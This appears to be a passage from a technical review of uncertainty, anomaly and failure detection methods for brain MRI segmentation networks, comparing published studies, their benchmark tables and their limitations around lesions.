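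Entropy can be high in a lesion whose brightness is typical of one tissue and whose position is typical of another. But if a network labels an old stroke cavity as fluid with a probability of 0.98, the entropy is about 0.11, the same as in a healthy ventricle labeled as fluid with that probability.

### Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles

Several predictions for the same scan can contain information that a single prediction lacks. Monte Carlo dropout produces them with one network. Dropout switches off a random part of the network at each training step so that the network does not come to depend on a few features. Developers normally turn dropout off after training, but for Monte Carlo dropout they leave it on and run the same scan through the network perhaps 20 times, with different parts switched off each time.

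A deep ensemble is a set of networks with the same design, each trained from different random starting weights. Training five networks takes five times as long as training one, but each network segments the scan only once.

With $M$ predictions $p_1,\dots,p_M$ for a voxel, the software calculates their average and then the mutual information:

$$\bar p = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p_m, \qquad I = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m)$$

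The first term of $I$ is the total uncertainty, and the second is the uncertainty within the individual predictions. Their difference, $I$, is the uncertainty due to disagreement between the predictions.

Mutual information helps distinguish ambiguity from unfamiliarity. A voxel that is half grey matter and half white matter is ambiguous, and would remain so however many brains the networks were trained on. Tissue unlike anything in the training set is unfamiliar, and the networks may give it different labels because they never learned the right one. The table shows each network's probabilities for three voxels, in the order grey matter, white matter, fluid.

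| Voxel | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 | Total entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Border of grey and white matter | 0.50, 0.50, 0 | 0.50, 0.50, 0 | 0.50, 0.50, 0 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Tumour that the networks label differently | 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.01, 0.98, 0.01 | 0.01, 0.01, 0.98 | 1.10 | 0.99 |
| Stroke cavity that all three label as fluid | 0.01, 0.01, 0.98 | 0.01, 0.01, 0.98 | 0.01, 0.01, 0.98 | 0.11 | 0 |

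Total entropy is high for both the border and the tumour, but only the tumour has high mutual information. The cavity scores low on both measures, although all three networks mislabel it. They learned from the same healthy scans with the same set of labels, and the cavity is as dark as fluid, so different starting weights do not lead them to label it differently. Adding more networks would therefore not help.

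Popescu, Sharp and colleagues (2022) point out in *Distributional Gaussian Processes Layers for Out-of-Distribution Detection* that networks may also disagree because their training data included too few examples of a familiar kind of input. Disagreement within an ensemble does not distinguish this case from truly unfamiliar input, so a region with high disagreement may be a rare but healthy variation.

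The extra predictions are not always worth computing. *U-SEG* (Smith and Ferrie, 2026) tested Monte Carlo dropout and other multiple-prediction methods on driving scenes. These methods often improved the detection of unfamiliar objects by more than 10% compared with a single network. But a single network was often as good or better at finding poor segmentations in the harder of two tasks, separating individual objects. The gains also varied with the dataset and network design. Street scenes are a poor guide to brain scans, but the result is a good reason to include plain softmax entropy in any local comparison.

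### Fourteen kinds of unusual scan

A year before their FRODO study, Lambert, Forbes and colleagues (2022) tested these measures on networks that outline white matter lesions on FLAIR scans (*Improving Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection for Medical Image Segmentation*). They trained the networks on scans of 93 people from three public datasets and kept scans of 50 others as ordinary test scans.

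They then assembled 14 kinds of unusual scan. Eight were altered copies of the ordinary test scans, with lower resolution, uneven brightness, movement, spikes, noise, ghosting, wrong scaling or missing slices. The other six were real images or realistic mistakes, including T1-weighted scans with and without contrast agent in place of FLAIR, scans with the skull left in, brain tumours, and multiple sclerosis scans from two other collections.

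Each method had two versions, one trained to outline only lesions and one trained to outline lesions and six anatomical regions, with simplified FastSurfer labels for the regions. The software averaged the uncertainty over all voxels to get one score per scan. The table gives AUROC for some of the tests. The Dice column gives lesion scores for the ensemble that also learned anatomy, which scored 0.68 on ordinary scans.

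| Unusual scans | Dice | Softmax, lesions only | Softmax, with anatomy | Ensemble, lesions only | Ensemble, with anatomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1-weighted with contrast agent | 0.00 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.49 | 1.00 |
| Brain tumours | – | 0.54 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Multiple sclerosis, another collection | 0.67 | 0.34 | 1.00 | 0.45 | 1.00 |
| Movement | 0.65 | 0.29 | 0.99 | 0.46 | 0.96 |
| Noise | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.98 | 0.57 | 0.97 |
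| Missing slices | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.15 | 0.52 | 0.67 |

Of the results here, the first row comes closest to showing that networks can agree on a wrong answer. The five lesion-only networks also had a Dice score of 0.00 on these scans but disagreed no more than on ordinary scans. This could happen if all five labelled nearly everything as background with high confidence. The ensemble that accepted 81% of unusual MRI scans in the histogram benchmark also consisted of networks that outlined only a lesion.

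Learning anatomy greatly improved detection. Lambert and colleagues suggest that a network trained only to find lesions discards information it doesn't need for that task, while one that must label the whole brain uses information from all of it. This is encouraging for tools such as FastSurfer and SynthSeg, which already label anatomy.

Missing slices were an exception. With anatomy labels, softmax uncertainty was lower on the cut scans than on ordinary ones in 85% of comparisons, probably because uncertainty is averaged over the scan and a scan with less brain has fewer uncertain borders. The spectral method from the previous section scored 0.96 on these scans and at least 0.88 on all 14 kinds, with or without anatomy labels.

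The ensemble with anatomy labels perfectly separated tumour scans from ordinary ones, but it did the same for multiple sclerosis scans from another collection, even though its lesion outlines on those scans were nearly as accurate as usual. It might therefore flag every patient at a new hospital, and its score for tumours could also be due to the change of collection. The lesion-only ensemble is better evidence that uncertainty can respond to disease, because it detected tumours well but did no better than chance on multiple sclerosis scans from the two other collections. Tumours and swelling are bright on FLAIR, as plaques are, so the networks may have differed in whether they outlined them.

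All of these networks were trained on scans of patients with lesions, so the study does not show how the uncertainty of a network trained on healthy subjects would change when a scan contains a lesion.

### Uncertainty that grows with distance

Popescu and colleagues tested a network trained on healthy subjects and designed to prevent confident errors on unfamiliar tissue. They wanted it to be distance-aware, meaning that its uncertainty rises as an input gets further from the training data. Softmax lacks this property because it only compares the available labels.

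Their network is built from Gaussian processes. A Gaussian process makes a prediction for a new input by comparing it with known examples. The similarity of two inputs $x$ and $x'$ falls as they get further apart:

$$k(x,x') = \sigma^2 \exp\!\left(-\frac{(x-x')^2}{\ell^2}\right)$$

The length $\ell$ sets how quickly it falls, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of a prediction made with no relevant examples. With a single known example at distance $d$, and no measurement noise, the variance of the prediction is

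$$v(d) = \sigma^2\left(1 - e^{-2d^2/\ell^2}\right)$$

The variance is 0 at the example itself, 39% of $\sigma^2$ at a distance of half a length, 86% at one length and nearly 100% at two. Far from every example, it returns to its maximum, whichever label is most likely.

Each layer of the network learns 250 reference points that stand in for the training data, because comparing each patch of a scan with every training patch would take far too long. The first layer compares small patches of the scan with its reference points. Later layers use filters to combine the results, as an ordinary network does, but replace the usual fixed activation functions with Gaussian processes.

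Stacking Gaussian processes can hide the uncertainty about an unfamiliar voxel, because in the usual method each layer passes on a random sample from its prediction. Suppose the predictions for a familiar and an unfamiliar voxel both have a mean of 0, but the standard deviation is 0.1 for the familiar voxel and 1 for the unfamiliar one. A sample for the unfamiliar voxel might be 0.05, and the next layer would then process that voxel as if it were familiar.

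Popescu and colleagues avoid this by passing on both the mean $m$ and the standard deviation $s$. The next layer compares whole distributions, using the Wasserstein-2 distance:

$$W_2^2 = (m_1-m_2)^2 + (s_1-s_2)^2$$

In the example, the distance is 0.9, so the next layer can still distinguish the two voxels. The researchers also limit the filter weights so that inputs close together in one layer stay close in the next. That limit alone does not prevent very different inputs from getting similar features. This problem, called feature collapse, may have weakened FRODO. The researchers worked out when collapse would occur in their design and saw no sign of it in small test problems.

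### A normal-brain network given tumours and plaques

The network, DistGP-Seg, labels grey matter, white matter and cerebrospinal fluid on FLAIR scans. Its training scans came from UK Biobank, a large British health study. From nearly 15,000 people, the researchers selected the 10% with the least white matter damage, all of whom radiologists had judged normal. They trained the network on half of this group and tested it on the other half, using labels from SPM12, a later version of SPM5.

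They then ran the network on scans from 285 BraTS patients with gliomas. To reduce scanner differences, they matched the intensity histograms of the two collections. They set thresholds that marked 0.1%, 0.5%, 1% or 5% of voxels in the healthy test scans as unusual, then measured how well the voxels marked in the BraTS scans overlapped with the tumour.

The comparison included three other networks with uncertainty measures. Two, OVA-DM and DUQ, use distances only in their last layer, and OVNNI doesn't use distances. The comparison also included published results for two autoencoders, VAE-LG and AAE-LG, which reconstruct healthy brains. The table gives Dice scores.

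| Method | Grey matter, healthy scans | Tumour, 0.1% threshold | Tumour, 0.5% | Tumour, 1% | Tumour, 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistGP-Seg | 0.823 | 0.512 | 0.571 | 0.532 | 0.489 |
| OVA-DM | 0.79 | 0.382 | 0.428 | 0.457 | 0.410 |
| DUQ | 0.825 | 0.068 | 0.121 | 0.169 | 0.182 |
| OVNNI | 0.77 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| VAE-LG | – | 0.259 | 0.407 | 0.448 | 0.303 |
| AAE-LG | – | 0.220 | 0.395 | 0.418 | 0.302 |
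| U-Net | 0.89 | – | – | – | – |

DistGP-Seg found tumours best at every threshold. This is stronger evidence of lesion detection than a high AUROC for whole scans, because a scanner difference that raised uncertainty throughout the brain would not produce a map that overlaps with the tumour. The comparison with the autoencoders is less direct, because their results came from a separate study with a similar setup.

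DistGP-Seg gave better warnings but lost some accuracy. It matched the U-Net on white matter (0.87 and 0.86) and came close on fluid (0.83 and 0.85), but was 0.07 lower on grey matter. Gaussian processes need so much computation that the network has only three layers, and each label depends on just 17 voxels along each axis, compared with 140 in the U-Net described earlier. With so little context, the network can detect tissue of unusual brightness or texture, but has little information for detecting a normal-looking structure in the wrong place.

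Even at the best threshold, false alarms would fill 0.5% of a healthy brain. In a brain of 1.2 litres, that is 6 cm³, more than the median stroke volume of 3.7 cm³ in the hippocampus study. At the 5% threshold, they would fill 60 cm³. False alarms could be more extensive in older patients, because the training set left out the people with the most white matter damage.

In the example images, DistGP-Seg also marked the edges of the ventricles in one patient at the 1% and 5% thresholds. In another, it missed part of the tumour at the two strictest thresholds. OVA-DM marked tissue outside the tumour almost at random in one case and covered too little of the tumour in another.

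Popescu and colleagues also ran DistGP-Seg on FLAIR scans of people with multiple sclerosis. It reliably marked large, connected areas of white matter damage but only some of the small, separate lesions, and in one example it marked too much. They showed these results only as images, without scores.

The researchers did not test Monte Carlo dropout or deep ensembles on the brain scans, so the study doesn't show that distance awareness is better than either. They did not test a simple brightness threshold, which might also find much of a tumour on FLAIR. BraTS has no labels for healthy tissue, so they could judge the segmentation around the tumours only by eye. Even when a map marks a tumour correctly, the network may have mislabelled the grey matter beside it.

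### Predicting the healthy brain

A model of normal anatomy can mark damage even when every segmentation network confidently gives the damaged area the same wrong label. If the model predicts white matter where the scan shows a fluid-filled cavity, the prediction differs greatly from the scan. UNA, which reconstructs healthy anatomy from a damaged scan, could be used this way, but most research has used models built specifically to find anomalies.

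Heer, Postels and colleagues (2021), in *The OOD Blind Spot of Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*, describe the common version, a variational autoencoder. One half of the network compresses a scan into a short code, and the other half rebuilds the scan from that code. Training uses only healthy brains, so the network should have no way to encode a lesion and should rebuild healthy tissue in its place. The software then compares the scan $x$ with the reconstruction $\hat x$ at each voxel $i$:

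$$r_i = |x_i - \hat x_i|$$

It marks every voxel where $r_i$ exceeds a threshold.

Suppose white matter on a FLAIR scan has a brightness of 100, and the model reconstructs both a plaque of brightness 180 and a faint lesion of brightness 115 as 100. The differences are then 80 for the plaque and only 15 for the faint lesion. Autoencoders also blur fine detail, so the difference might reach 20 along the healthy folds of the cortex. A threshold of 30 therefore detects the plaque but misses the faint lesion, and lowering it to 10 detects both but also marks healthy cortex.

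Frotscher, Baumgartner and Wolfers (2025), in *Deep Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Brain Imaging*, identify two assumptions behind this approach. The first is that a model trained on healthy brains always produces a healthy brain, but it may copy part of the lesion. If it rebuilds the plaque with a brightness of 150, the difference falls from 80 to 30. The second is that the difference in brightness measures abnormality well. This measure treats each voxel separately, so a faint but continuous lesion gets no more weight than scattered noise of the same strength.

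### Lesions and scanner changes look alike

A reconstruction can also differ from the scan because the model wasn't trained on scans from that scanner. Heer and colleagues trained an autoencoder on T2-weighted scans of 653 healthy people and tested it on BraTS. Average reconstruction error separated BraTS slices with tumours from the healthy training population with an AUROC of 0.92, but the AUROC was 0.84 for BraTS slices without a tumour. Matching the intensity histograms made almost no difference (0.85). Some of these slices may contain subtle damage, since they come from patients with tumours, but the scanners and settings differed too.

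The researchers tried to tell the two causes apart by the pattern of the errors. A lesion should concentrate large errors in a small area, while a scanner change should spread them over the brain. They measured this spread with the entropy of the error map. In separating slices with tumours from healthy slices from both collections, this gave an AUROC of 0.65, worse than the 0.72 from the average error alone.

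A hospital should therefore check a normal-anatomy model on lesion-free scans from its own scanner before treating the marked areas as disease.

### The December 2025 benchmark

Frotscher and colleagues compared eight methods on a much larger scale. They trained on about 3,000 healthy people aged 6 to 89, with separate models for T1-weighted and T2-weighted scans. The test sets contained 2,221 T1-weighted and 1,262 T2-weighted scans of healthy people and patients.

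Four methods reconstruct the image. The best of these, Disyre, learns to remove artificial anomalies of random shape, texture and brightness that have been added to healthy scans. ANDi is a diffusion model that looks for unusual differences at several stages of noise removal. The other four methods use features from networks trained on photographs. FAE reconstructs the features, while PatchCore stores features of healthy patches and measures the distance from each new patch to the nearest stored one.

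The researchers used about 92 validation scans, which included tumours, strokes, multiple sclerosis and other white matter lesions, to set one threshold per method and type of scan. They trained the models without lesion outlines but needed the outlines to choose the thresholds. The table gives the average Dice score for the lesion.

| Test scans | Disyre | ANDi | FAE | PatchCore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
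| Tumours, T2-weighted | 0.645 | 0.425 | 0.467 | 0.372 |
| Tumours, T1-weighted | 0.264 | 0.232 | 0.437 | 0.321 |
| Strokes, T1-weighted, familiar scanners | 0.432 | 0.281 | 0.183 | 0.148 |
| Strokes, T1-weighted, new scanners | 0.384 | 0.209 | 0.166 | 0.149 |
| Multiple sclerosis, T2-weighted | 0.172 | 0.104 | 0.031 | 0.015 |
| White matter lesions, T1-weighted | 0.109 | 0.052 | 0.016 | 0.049 |

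Disyre's score for tumours was 0.645 on T2-weighted scans but only 0.264 on T1-weighted scans, where lesions often stand out less. This is inconvenient for hospitals because most anatomy software uses T1-weighted scans. If a patient also has a T2-weighted or FLAIR scan, that scan may be better for finding the lesion.

To separate the effect of lesion size from that of the scanner, Frotscher and colleagues divided the stroke patients into four groups by total lesion volume, then compared familiar and new scanners within each group. Lesion size had the stronger influence overall, and every method did worse as lesions got smaller. A new scanner significantly lowered the scores of most reconstruction methods when lesions were large, but had little effect when they were small because the scores were already low.

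Changing the scanner hardly affected the feature methods, except FAE. But none of them scored above 0.18 for strokes on new scanners, and Disyre scored 0.38 despite its drop. A method that misses most of the lesion on every scanner is of little use to a hospital, even if its performance is stable.

The methods also produced false alarms on scans of healthy people, and the number of false alarms varied between collections of scans. Most methods did worst on older 1.5-tesla scans, which were rare in the training set. In a study of healthy ageing, all eight methods marked more healthy tissue as abnormal in older people than in younger ones, and more in men than in women. Tests on young volunteers would therefore underestimate how many false alarms a memory clinic would see.

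More healthy training scans are unlikely to solve these problems. When the researchers cut the training set to 92 scans, about 3% of its original size, nearly all the retrained methods had almost the same Dice scores on the validation scans. A model can learn from healthy brains how normal anatomy varies, but not which small deviations are signs of disease.

### Large and small strokes

*Unsupervised Detection of Post-Stroke Brain Abnormalities* (Mahé, Bannier and colleagues, October 2025) examines the effect of lesion size more closely. It uses REFLECT, a model that learns to restore artificially damaged slices to their healthy originals. For a patient, the model makes this change in five small steps, and the software marks where the result differs from the patient's scan.

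They trained one version on 11,620 slices from healthy people and another on 3,384 slices with no outlined stroke from stroke patients in ATLAS. They tested both on the central slice from each of 66 other ATLAS patients, and 51 of these slices contained strokes. The table gives Dice scores, where "small" means the smallest quarter of lesions and "large" means the largest quarter.

| Strokes | Trained on healthy people | Trained on lesion-free slices from patients |
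|---|---|---|
| All | 0.366 | 0.270 |
| Small | 0.060 | 0.074 |
| Medium | 0.401 | 0.198 |
| Large | 0.609 | 0.600 |

Training on healthy people helped mainly with medium-sized strokes. Mahé and colleagues suggest that slices without an outlined stroke may still contain subtle damage, which the model then learns as normal. The healthy training set was also more than three times as large, which could also explain the improvement. That explanation is less likely because most methods in the benchmark by Frotscher and colleagues gained little from extra scans, but the benchmark did not include REFLECT.

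Two experts had also marked changes outside the stroke, such as enlarged ventricles and widened grooves in the cortex. These matter for anatomy software because they can disturb the labels too. With a very low threshold, the version trained on healthy people found 62% of these changes and the other version found 43%, averaged over four settings that allowed between 0.25 and 1.5 false alarms per slice. If other slices had as many false alarms as the central one, a scan of 20 slices would have between 5 and 30.

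A single threshold could not detect both strokes and the other changes well. At the high threshold that worked best for strokes, the healthy-trained version found only 12% of the other changes. Mahé and colleagues report that its signal reached at most 0.16 in those areas, compared with 0.64 in strokes. A hospital that wants to find both would need two maps with separate thresholds, and should not treat an empty map as evidence that the brain has no small lesions.

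## Flagging failed segmentations and setting the alarm threshold

Failure detection predicts which segmentations are too poor to use, without comparing them to a reference. It assesses the segmentation itself because an unusual scan may still be segmented well, and an anomaly map with nothing marked on it doesn't guarantee a good segmentation. A detector gives every segmentation a confidence score, and staff review those that score below a threshold.

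### Ranking segmentations by expected quality

A confidence score can flag failed segmentations without accurately estimating Dice. Suppose three segmentations have true Dice scores of 0.85, 0.70 and 0.20, and a detector gives them confidence scores of 0.99, 0.95 and 0.70. A threshold of 0.80 sends only the worst one for review. Zenk and colleagues therefore treat failure detection as a ranking task.

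Once a hospital has defined a failure, for example as a hippocampal Dice below 0.8, it can describe any alarm threshold with three numbers. Sensitivity is the share of failures that trigger an alarm, and the false alarm rate is the share of good segmentations that trigger one. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, and it depends on both rates and on how common failures are.

These numbers count a Dice of 0.79 and a Dice of 0.10 as the same failure. A risk-coverage curve keeps the difference. Coverage is the share of scans that the hospital accepts without review, and selective risk is the average error among them:

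$$R(\tau) = \frac{\sum_i r_i\,[\kappa_i \ge \tau]}{\sum_i [\kappa_i \ge \tau]}$$

Here $r_i$ is the error of scan $i$ (1 minus Dice), $\kappa_i$ is its confidence score and $\tau$ is the threshold. The square bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. As the threshold rises, staff review more scans, and with a good detector the error among the remaining scans falls. The average of $R$ over all levels of coverage is the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), and lower values are better.

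Zenk and colleagues give an example with four scans, whose errors are 0.10, 0.50, 0.70 and 0.72. The table shows the average error among accepted scans under a perfect ranking and under two faulty rankings.

| Ranking | 1 accepted | 2 accepted | 3 accepted | 4 accepted | AURC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.335 |
| Best two swapped | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.435 |
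| Worst two swapped | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.336 |

Rank correlation is 0.8 whether the two best or the two worst segmentations in a ranking are swapped, but the first swap puts a poor segmentation ahead of the only good one, while the second hardly matters.

AURC also falls when the segmentation network makes fewer errors, so detectors are easiest to compare on the same network's output. It averages over all thresholds, including ones that no hospital would use, such as one that sends 90% of scans for review. A hospital that needs an average Dice of at least 0.9 among accepted scans can use the point on the curve where accepted scans reach that average.

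### Pairwise Dice between ensemble members

Pairwise Dice measures how much the networks in an ensemble disagree about the final label map. With $M$ networks and segmentations $P_1,\dots,P_M$, it is

$$\bar D = \frac{2}{M(M-1)}\sum_{i<j}\text{Dice}(P_i,P_j)$$

Pairwise Dice compares the segmentations from each pair of networks, so five networks give ten comparisons. Uncertainty averaged over voxels tends to be higher for large structures, because they have longer borders and border voxels are usually uncertain. Pairwise Dice avoids much of this bias by measuring disagreement relative to the structure's size.

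Zenk and colleagues compared it with other detectors on six collections, two of brain tumours and one each of the heart, the prostate, lungs with COVID-19 and kidney tumours. Five of the test sets differed from the training data, for example in scanner make, hospital, tumour grade or artificial damage. They trained 25 U-Nets per collection to check whether a result depended on one network that happened to perform well.

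Pairwise Dice with an ensemble was the best method overall, closely followed by pairwise Dice with Monte Carlo dropout. Compared with the average entropy of a single network, the ensemble version lowered AURC by more than 0.1 on the kidney and COVID-19 scans. That corresponds to a rise of 0.1 in the Dice of accepted scans, averaged over all thresholds. Part of the gain comes from the ensemble's better segmentations.

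A network trained to predict Dice directly often ranked third but did badly on prostate scans, where it had only 26 training cases. Mahalanobis distance ranked first on most datasets at detecting unusual scans but was not among the best methods at detecting failed segmentations. A hospital that chose a failure detector by how well it detects unusual scans could therefore choose the wrong one.

Pairwise Dice misses failures when the networks make the same error. In one kidney scan, the whole ensemble labelled masses outside the kidneys, so pairwise Dice was high despite the failure. It would also miss the stroke cavity in the earlier example, which all three networks labelled as fluid. The benchmark cannot show how often this happens in networks that label normal brain anatomy, because it included none.

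### SynthSeg+ and its quality scores

SynthSeg+ is a version of SynthSeg that copes better with noisy and low-resolution hospital scans. It includes a network that predicts Dice scores for ten regions from the segmentation alone. To train this network, Billot, Magdamo and colleagues (2023, *Robust machine learning segmentation for large-scale analysis of heterogeneous clinical brain MRI*) degraded real scans with warps, blur, noise and uneven brightness, often severely enough to make the segmentation fail. They then segmented the degraded scans, calculated the true Dice scores from reference labels, and trained the network to predict those scores.

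The test of SynthSeg+ used 594 scans, including 94 that were almost unusable because they showed the wrong organ, cut off part of the brain or had severe artefacts. An expert rejected 18.2% of the segmentations, or about 108. SynthSeg+ rejected a segmentation if any region scored below 0.65.

The paper reports a sensitivity of 0.999, a specificity of 0.906 and an accuracy of 0.981. These figures are consistent only if "sensitivity" refers to good segmentations, so SynthSeg+ accepted 99.9% of the good segmentations and flagged 90.6% of the failures (about 98 of 108).

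Most of those failures were easy to notice. Without the 94 nearly unusable scans, the expert's rejection rate was 4.9%, or about 24 of 500. If all ten missed failures were among those 24, SynthSeg+ caught only about 60% of the failures on otherwise usable scans. The 500 scans came from at most 62 people, all with memory complaints, and the researchers had removed scans with visible errors in their FreeSurfer reference labels. Billot and colleagues leave measuring performance on different diseases to future work.

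Even a perfect prediction of Dice would be a poor alarm for errors beside a lesion. If a network misses a fraction $f$ of a region and adds nothing, then

$$\text{Dice} = \frac{2(1-f)}{2-f}$$

Dice falls to 0.65 only when $f$ reaches 0.52, so the network could miss half the region without triggering an alarm. In the earlier example of a structure that lost 60% of its voxels in the zone beside a lesion, overall Dice was still 0.97.

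In *QC Synthseg*, a message to users, SynthSeg developer Iglesias (2025) suggests a threshold of 0.7. That threshold lowers the possible loss only to 46%. Iglesias describes the scores as good at detecting larger mistakes and scans that cut off part of the brain, but writes in a follow-up that the developers have never examined which features the quality network uses.

The network also cannot compare the labels with the tissue, because it never receives the scan. If SynthSeg+ labels a stroke cavity as ventricle, the result may look like the large ventricle of an older person. *A Contrast-Agnostic Method for Ultra-High Resolution Claustrum Segmentation* (2024) notes a similar limit in its quality check, which compares each segmentation with 18 manual outlines from other people. A high score indicates that the segmented anatomy is plausible, but the segmentation may still be wrong for the patient.

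### Quality scores beside tumours

In *Deep learning-based brain segmentation model performance validation with clinical radiotherapy CT*, Huisman, Maspero and colleagues (2024) tested these scores on 260 pairs of CT and MRI scans from radiotherapy patients with brain tumours. They segmented both scans in each pair with SynthSeg's robust mode and used the MRI segmentation as the reference for the CT one. Because average scores differed between regions, they chose a separate threshold for each region instead of using 0.65 for all of them.

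Removing low-scoring regions raised the median Dice between CT and MRI segmentations from 0.66 to 0.76, but improved the median 95th-percentile Hausdorff distance by only 0.05 mm. The scores therefore help find CT segmentations that differ greatly from the MRI ones, but neither Dice nor Hausdorff distance shows whether the MRI segmentation was right.

The mean quality score can stay high when a segmentation fails only locally. In one patient, the CT and MRI segmentations both failed around the tumour and the treated tissue, yet the MRI score was 0.813. The CT segmentation also failed in the brainstem, the cerebellum and the opposite side of the cortex, and its score was correctly low, at 0.364. Another patient, whose segmentations captured nearly all the normal-looking brain, had an MRI score only 0.038 higher than the first patient's.

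A mean score can hide a low score in one region, but the MRI scores did not lead Huisman and colleagues to remove any region that they had not already removed because of its CT score. They also found ventricle and grey matter regions that had adequate scores but did not overlap at all between CT and MRI. They excluded these regions from the Dice calculation, along with labels missing from CT. All of them lay in areas affected by tumours, so the reported Dice leaves out some of the worst errors. On this evidence, a high SynthSeg score does not justify skipping a check of the tissue beside a lesion.

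The score can also be low for reasons other than a poor segmentation. Dorfschmidt, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *AI segmentation requires accounting for brain size to maintain performance*, found that only 36% of 3,069 infant scans passed the 0.65 threshold. Enlarging the brains to adult size and cropping the surrounding anatomy raised the pass rate to 91%. On 57 infant scans with expert labels, enlargement alone improved Dice, but the quality scores rose only when the researchers also cropped the scans.

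Averaging the regional scores can weaken the alarm further. *Brain MRI signatures across sex and CSF Alzheimer's disease biomarkers* kept scans whose average score over the subcortical regions was above 0.65. Regional scores of 0.85, 0.85 and 0.30 average 0.67, so the scan would pass, whereas the original rule would reject it because of the third region.

### Replacing the context of a glioma scan

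A single network can also produce several segmentations for comparison. Le, Tran and Le (2026), in *Counterfactual Context Auditing for Glioma Segmentation Failure Detection Across MRI Datasets*, published such a method in July. It tests whether a tumour outline depends on the overall look of the scan, which they call its context. The method changes the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of each feature map $F$ to those of a training scan, $\mu'$ and $\sigma'$:

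$$\tilde F = \sigma'\,\frac{F-\mu}{\sigma} + \mu'$$

A value of 12 in a map with mean 10 and standard deviation 2 is one standard deviation above the mean. If the training scan's map has mean 4 and standard deviation 1, the new value is 5, also one standard deviation above the mean. The software rescales the maps this way at five levels of the network, produces a new tumour outline, and repeats the process with four training scans. Low Dice between the new outlines and the original one triggers an alarm.

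The researchers trained networks on two glioma collections, BraTS and UTSW, and tested each network on both. They counted the worst fifth of segmentations in each test as failures, so a perfect detector would catch all of them by flagging 20% of scans. The table gives averages over the four tests.

| Detector | Networks needed | AUROC | Failures caught with 20% reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 1 | 0.836 | 56% |
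| Disagreement between transformed copies of the scan | 1 | 0.863 | 65% |
| Ensemble disagreement | 3 | 0.872 | 65% |
| Context replacement | 1 | 0.873 | 64% |
| Context replacement and entropy | 1 | 0.891 | 67% |

Context replacement performed as well as the ensemble but needed only one network instead of three. Adding entropy helped a little, but the combination still missed a third of the failures. Le and colleagues chose this combination using these same tests, so they call for independent validation.

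They also trained a network to keep its outlines the same when the context changed. Its segmentations did not consistently improve, and context replacement became worse at detecting failures. A network that produces the same outline in every context will do so even when the outline is wrong, so stability becomes a weaker sign of accuracy. The same concern applies to Himmetoglu and colleagues' method, which makes anatomy labels insensitive to the contents of a lesion, so a hospital that trains a network this way should not rely on that insensitivity as its quality check.

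All the networks in the study had learned to outline tumours. The means and standard deviations contain information about disease as well as the scanner, since a simple classifier could predict tumour grade from them with 77% balanced accuracy. Context replacement may therefore behave differently with a network trained on healthy anatomy.

### Checking a tool without access to its network

Hospitals often buy software that returns only a label map. In November 2026, Joham and colleagues tested detectors that need only the scan and the predicted outline. One measures the outline's roundness, flatness, greatest diameter and other shape features, then calculates their Mahalanobis distance from those of correctly labelled training cases. Another uses DINOv3 features from the area around the outline.

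They compared these with pairwise Dice and reverse classification accuracy, which aligns the patient's scan with reference scans, transfers the predicted outline to them, and takes the best Dice against their reference labels. The table gives excess AURC, which is the AURC minus that of a perfect ranking, averaged over hospitals or collections.

| Detector | Hippocampus | Prostate |
|---|---|---|
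| Pairwise Dice, five networks | 0.015 | 0.037 |
| Reverse classification accuracy | 0.019 | 0.022 |
| DINOv3 features with the outline | 0.022 | 0.030 |
| Shape of the outline | 0.026 | 0.028 |
| Radiomic features of the whole image | 0.040 | 0.056 |

A simple shape measurement does much better than whole-image features. For the hippocampus, pairwise Dice was better still, though its advantage over the DINOv3 method was only borderline significant.

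Checks based on shape can fail around lesions. They could pass a normal-looking hippocampus drawn in the wrong place, or flag a badly shrunken one that was labelled correctly. Reverse classification accuracy depends on aligning the scans, and Joham and colleagues warn that alignment can fail silently. Large lesions make such failures more likely.

They also found that ranking patients from several hospitals together can make a detector look better than it is. Average Dice at the five prostate test sites ranged from 0.18 to 0.89, so a detector could score well just by recognising the difficult sites. One whole-image radiomic method had an excess AURC (lower is better) of 0.055 when the researchers combined the sites and 0.075 when they ranked patients within each site. The within-site figure is more relevant to a hospital choosing which of its own patients to review.

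### A deployed liver tool

In *A Real-World Evaluation of Failure Detection for Liver CT Segmentation*, Bennett, Woodland and colleagues (June 2026) tested six failure detectors on a tool already in use at a cancer hospital. They set thresholds on 400 routine scans, then tested them on 400 more internal scans and 100 external scans from 69 sites. Doctors judged whether each liver outline needed major edits.

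The researchers introduced pairwise surface Dice, which measures how much of the outlines lies within 2 mm of each other. Ordinary Dice can stay high despite a serious border error in an organ as large as the liver. In the table, energy is a confidence measure calculated from the network's scores before softmax. Temperature scaling adjusts how extreme the softmax probabilities are.

| Detector | Internal failures caught (of 13) | Internal false alarms | External failures caught (of 5) | External false alarms |
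|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 54% | 20% | 40% | 48% |
| Energy | 31% | 15% | 0% | 40% |
| Temperature scaling | 15% | 4% | 20% | 17% |
| Ensemble uncertainty | 77% | 37% | 100% | 46% |
| Pairwise Dice | 85% | 23% | 100% | 24% |
| Pairwise surface Dice | 100% | 12% | 100% | 23% |

Pairwise surface Dice caught all 18 failures, but a detector that catches 85% of failures in the long run would still catch all 18 about 5% of the time. Only about 13 of the metric's 59 alarms on internal scans were correct, because failures were rare. With the same threshold, its false alarm rate nearly doubled on external scans.

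The definition of failure also affected the results. One radiologist judged the scans used to set the thresholds and rejected 13% of the outlines. Three readers judged the test scans by majority vote and rejected 3% of the internal outlines and 5% of the external ones. The same radiologist alone would have rejected 10% and 12%, respectively.

These results may not apply to brain segmentation. The liver is one large organ with one label, and the most common failure was an outline that missed part of its left lobe. A brain segmentation network divides the tissue among dozens of neighbouring structures and can give a lesion any of their labels. An equivalent test for brains would need routine scans of patients with strokes and tumours, and expert judgements of the healthy structures.

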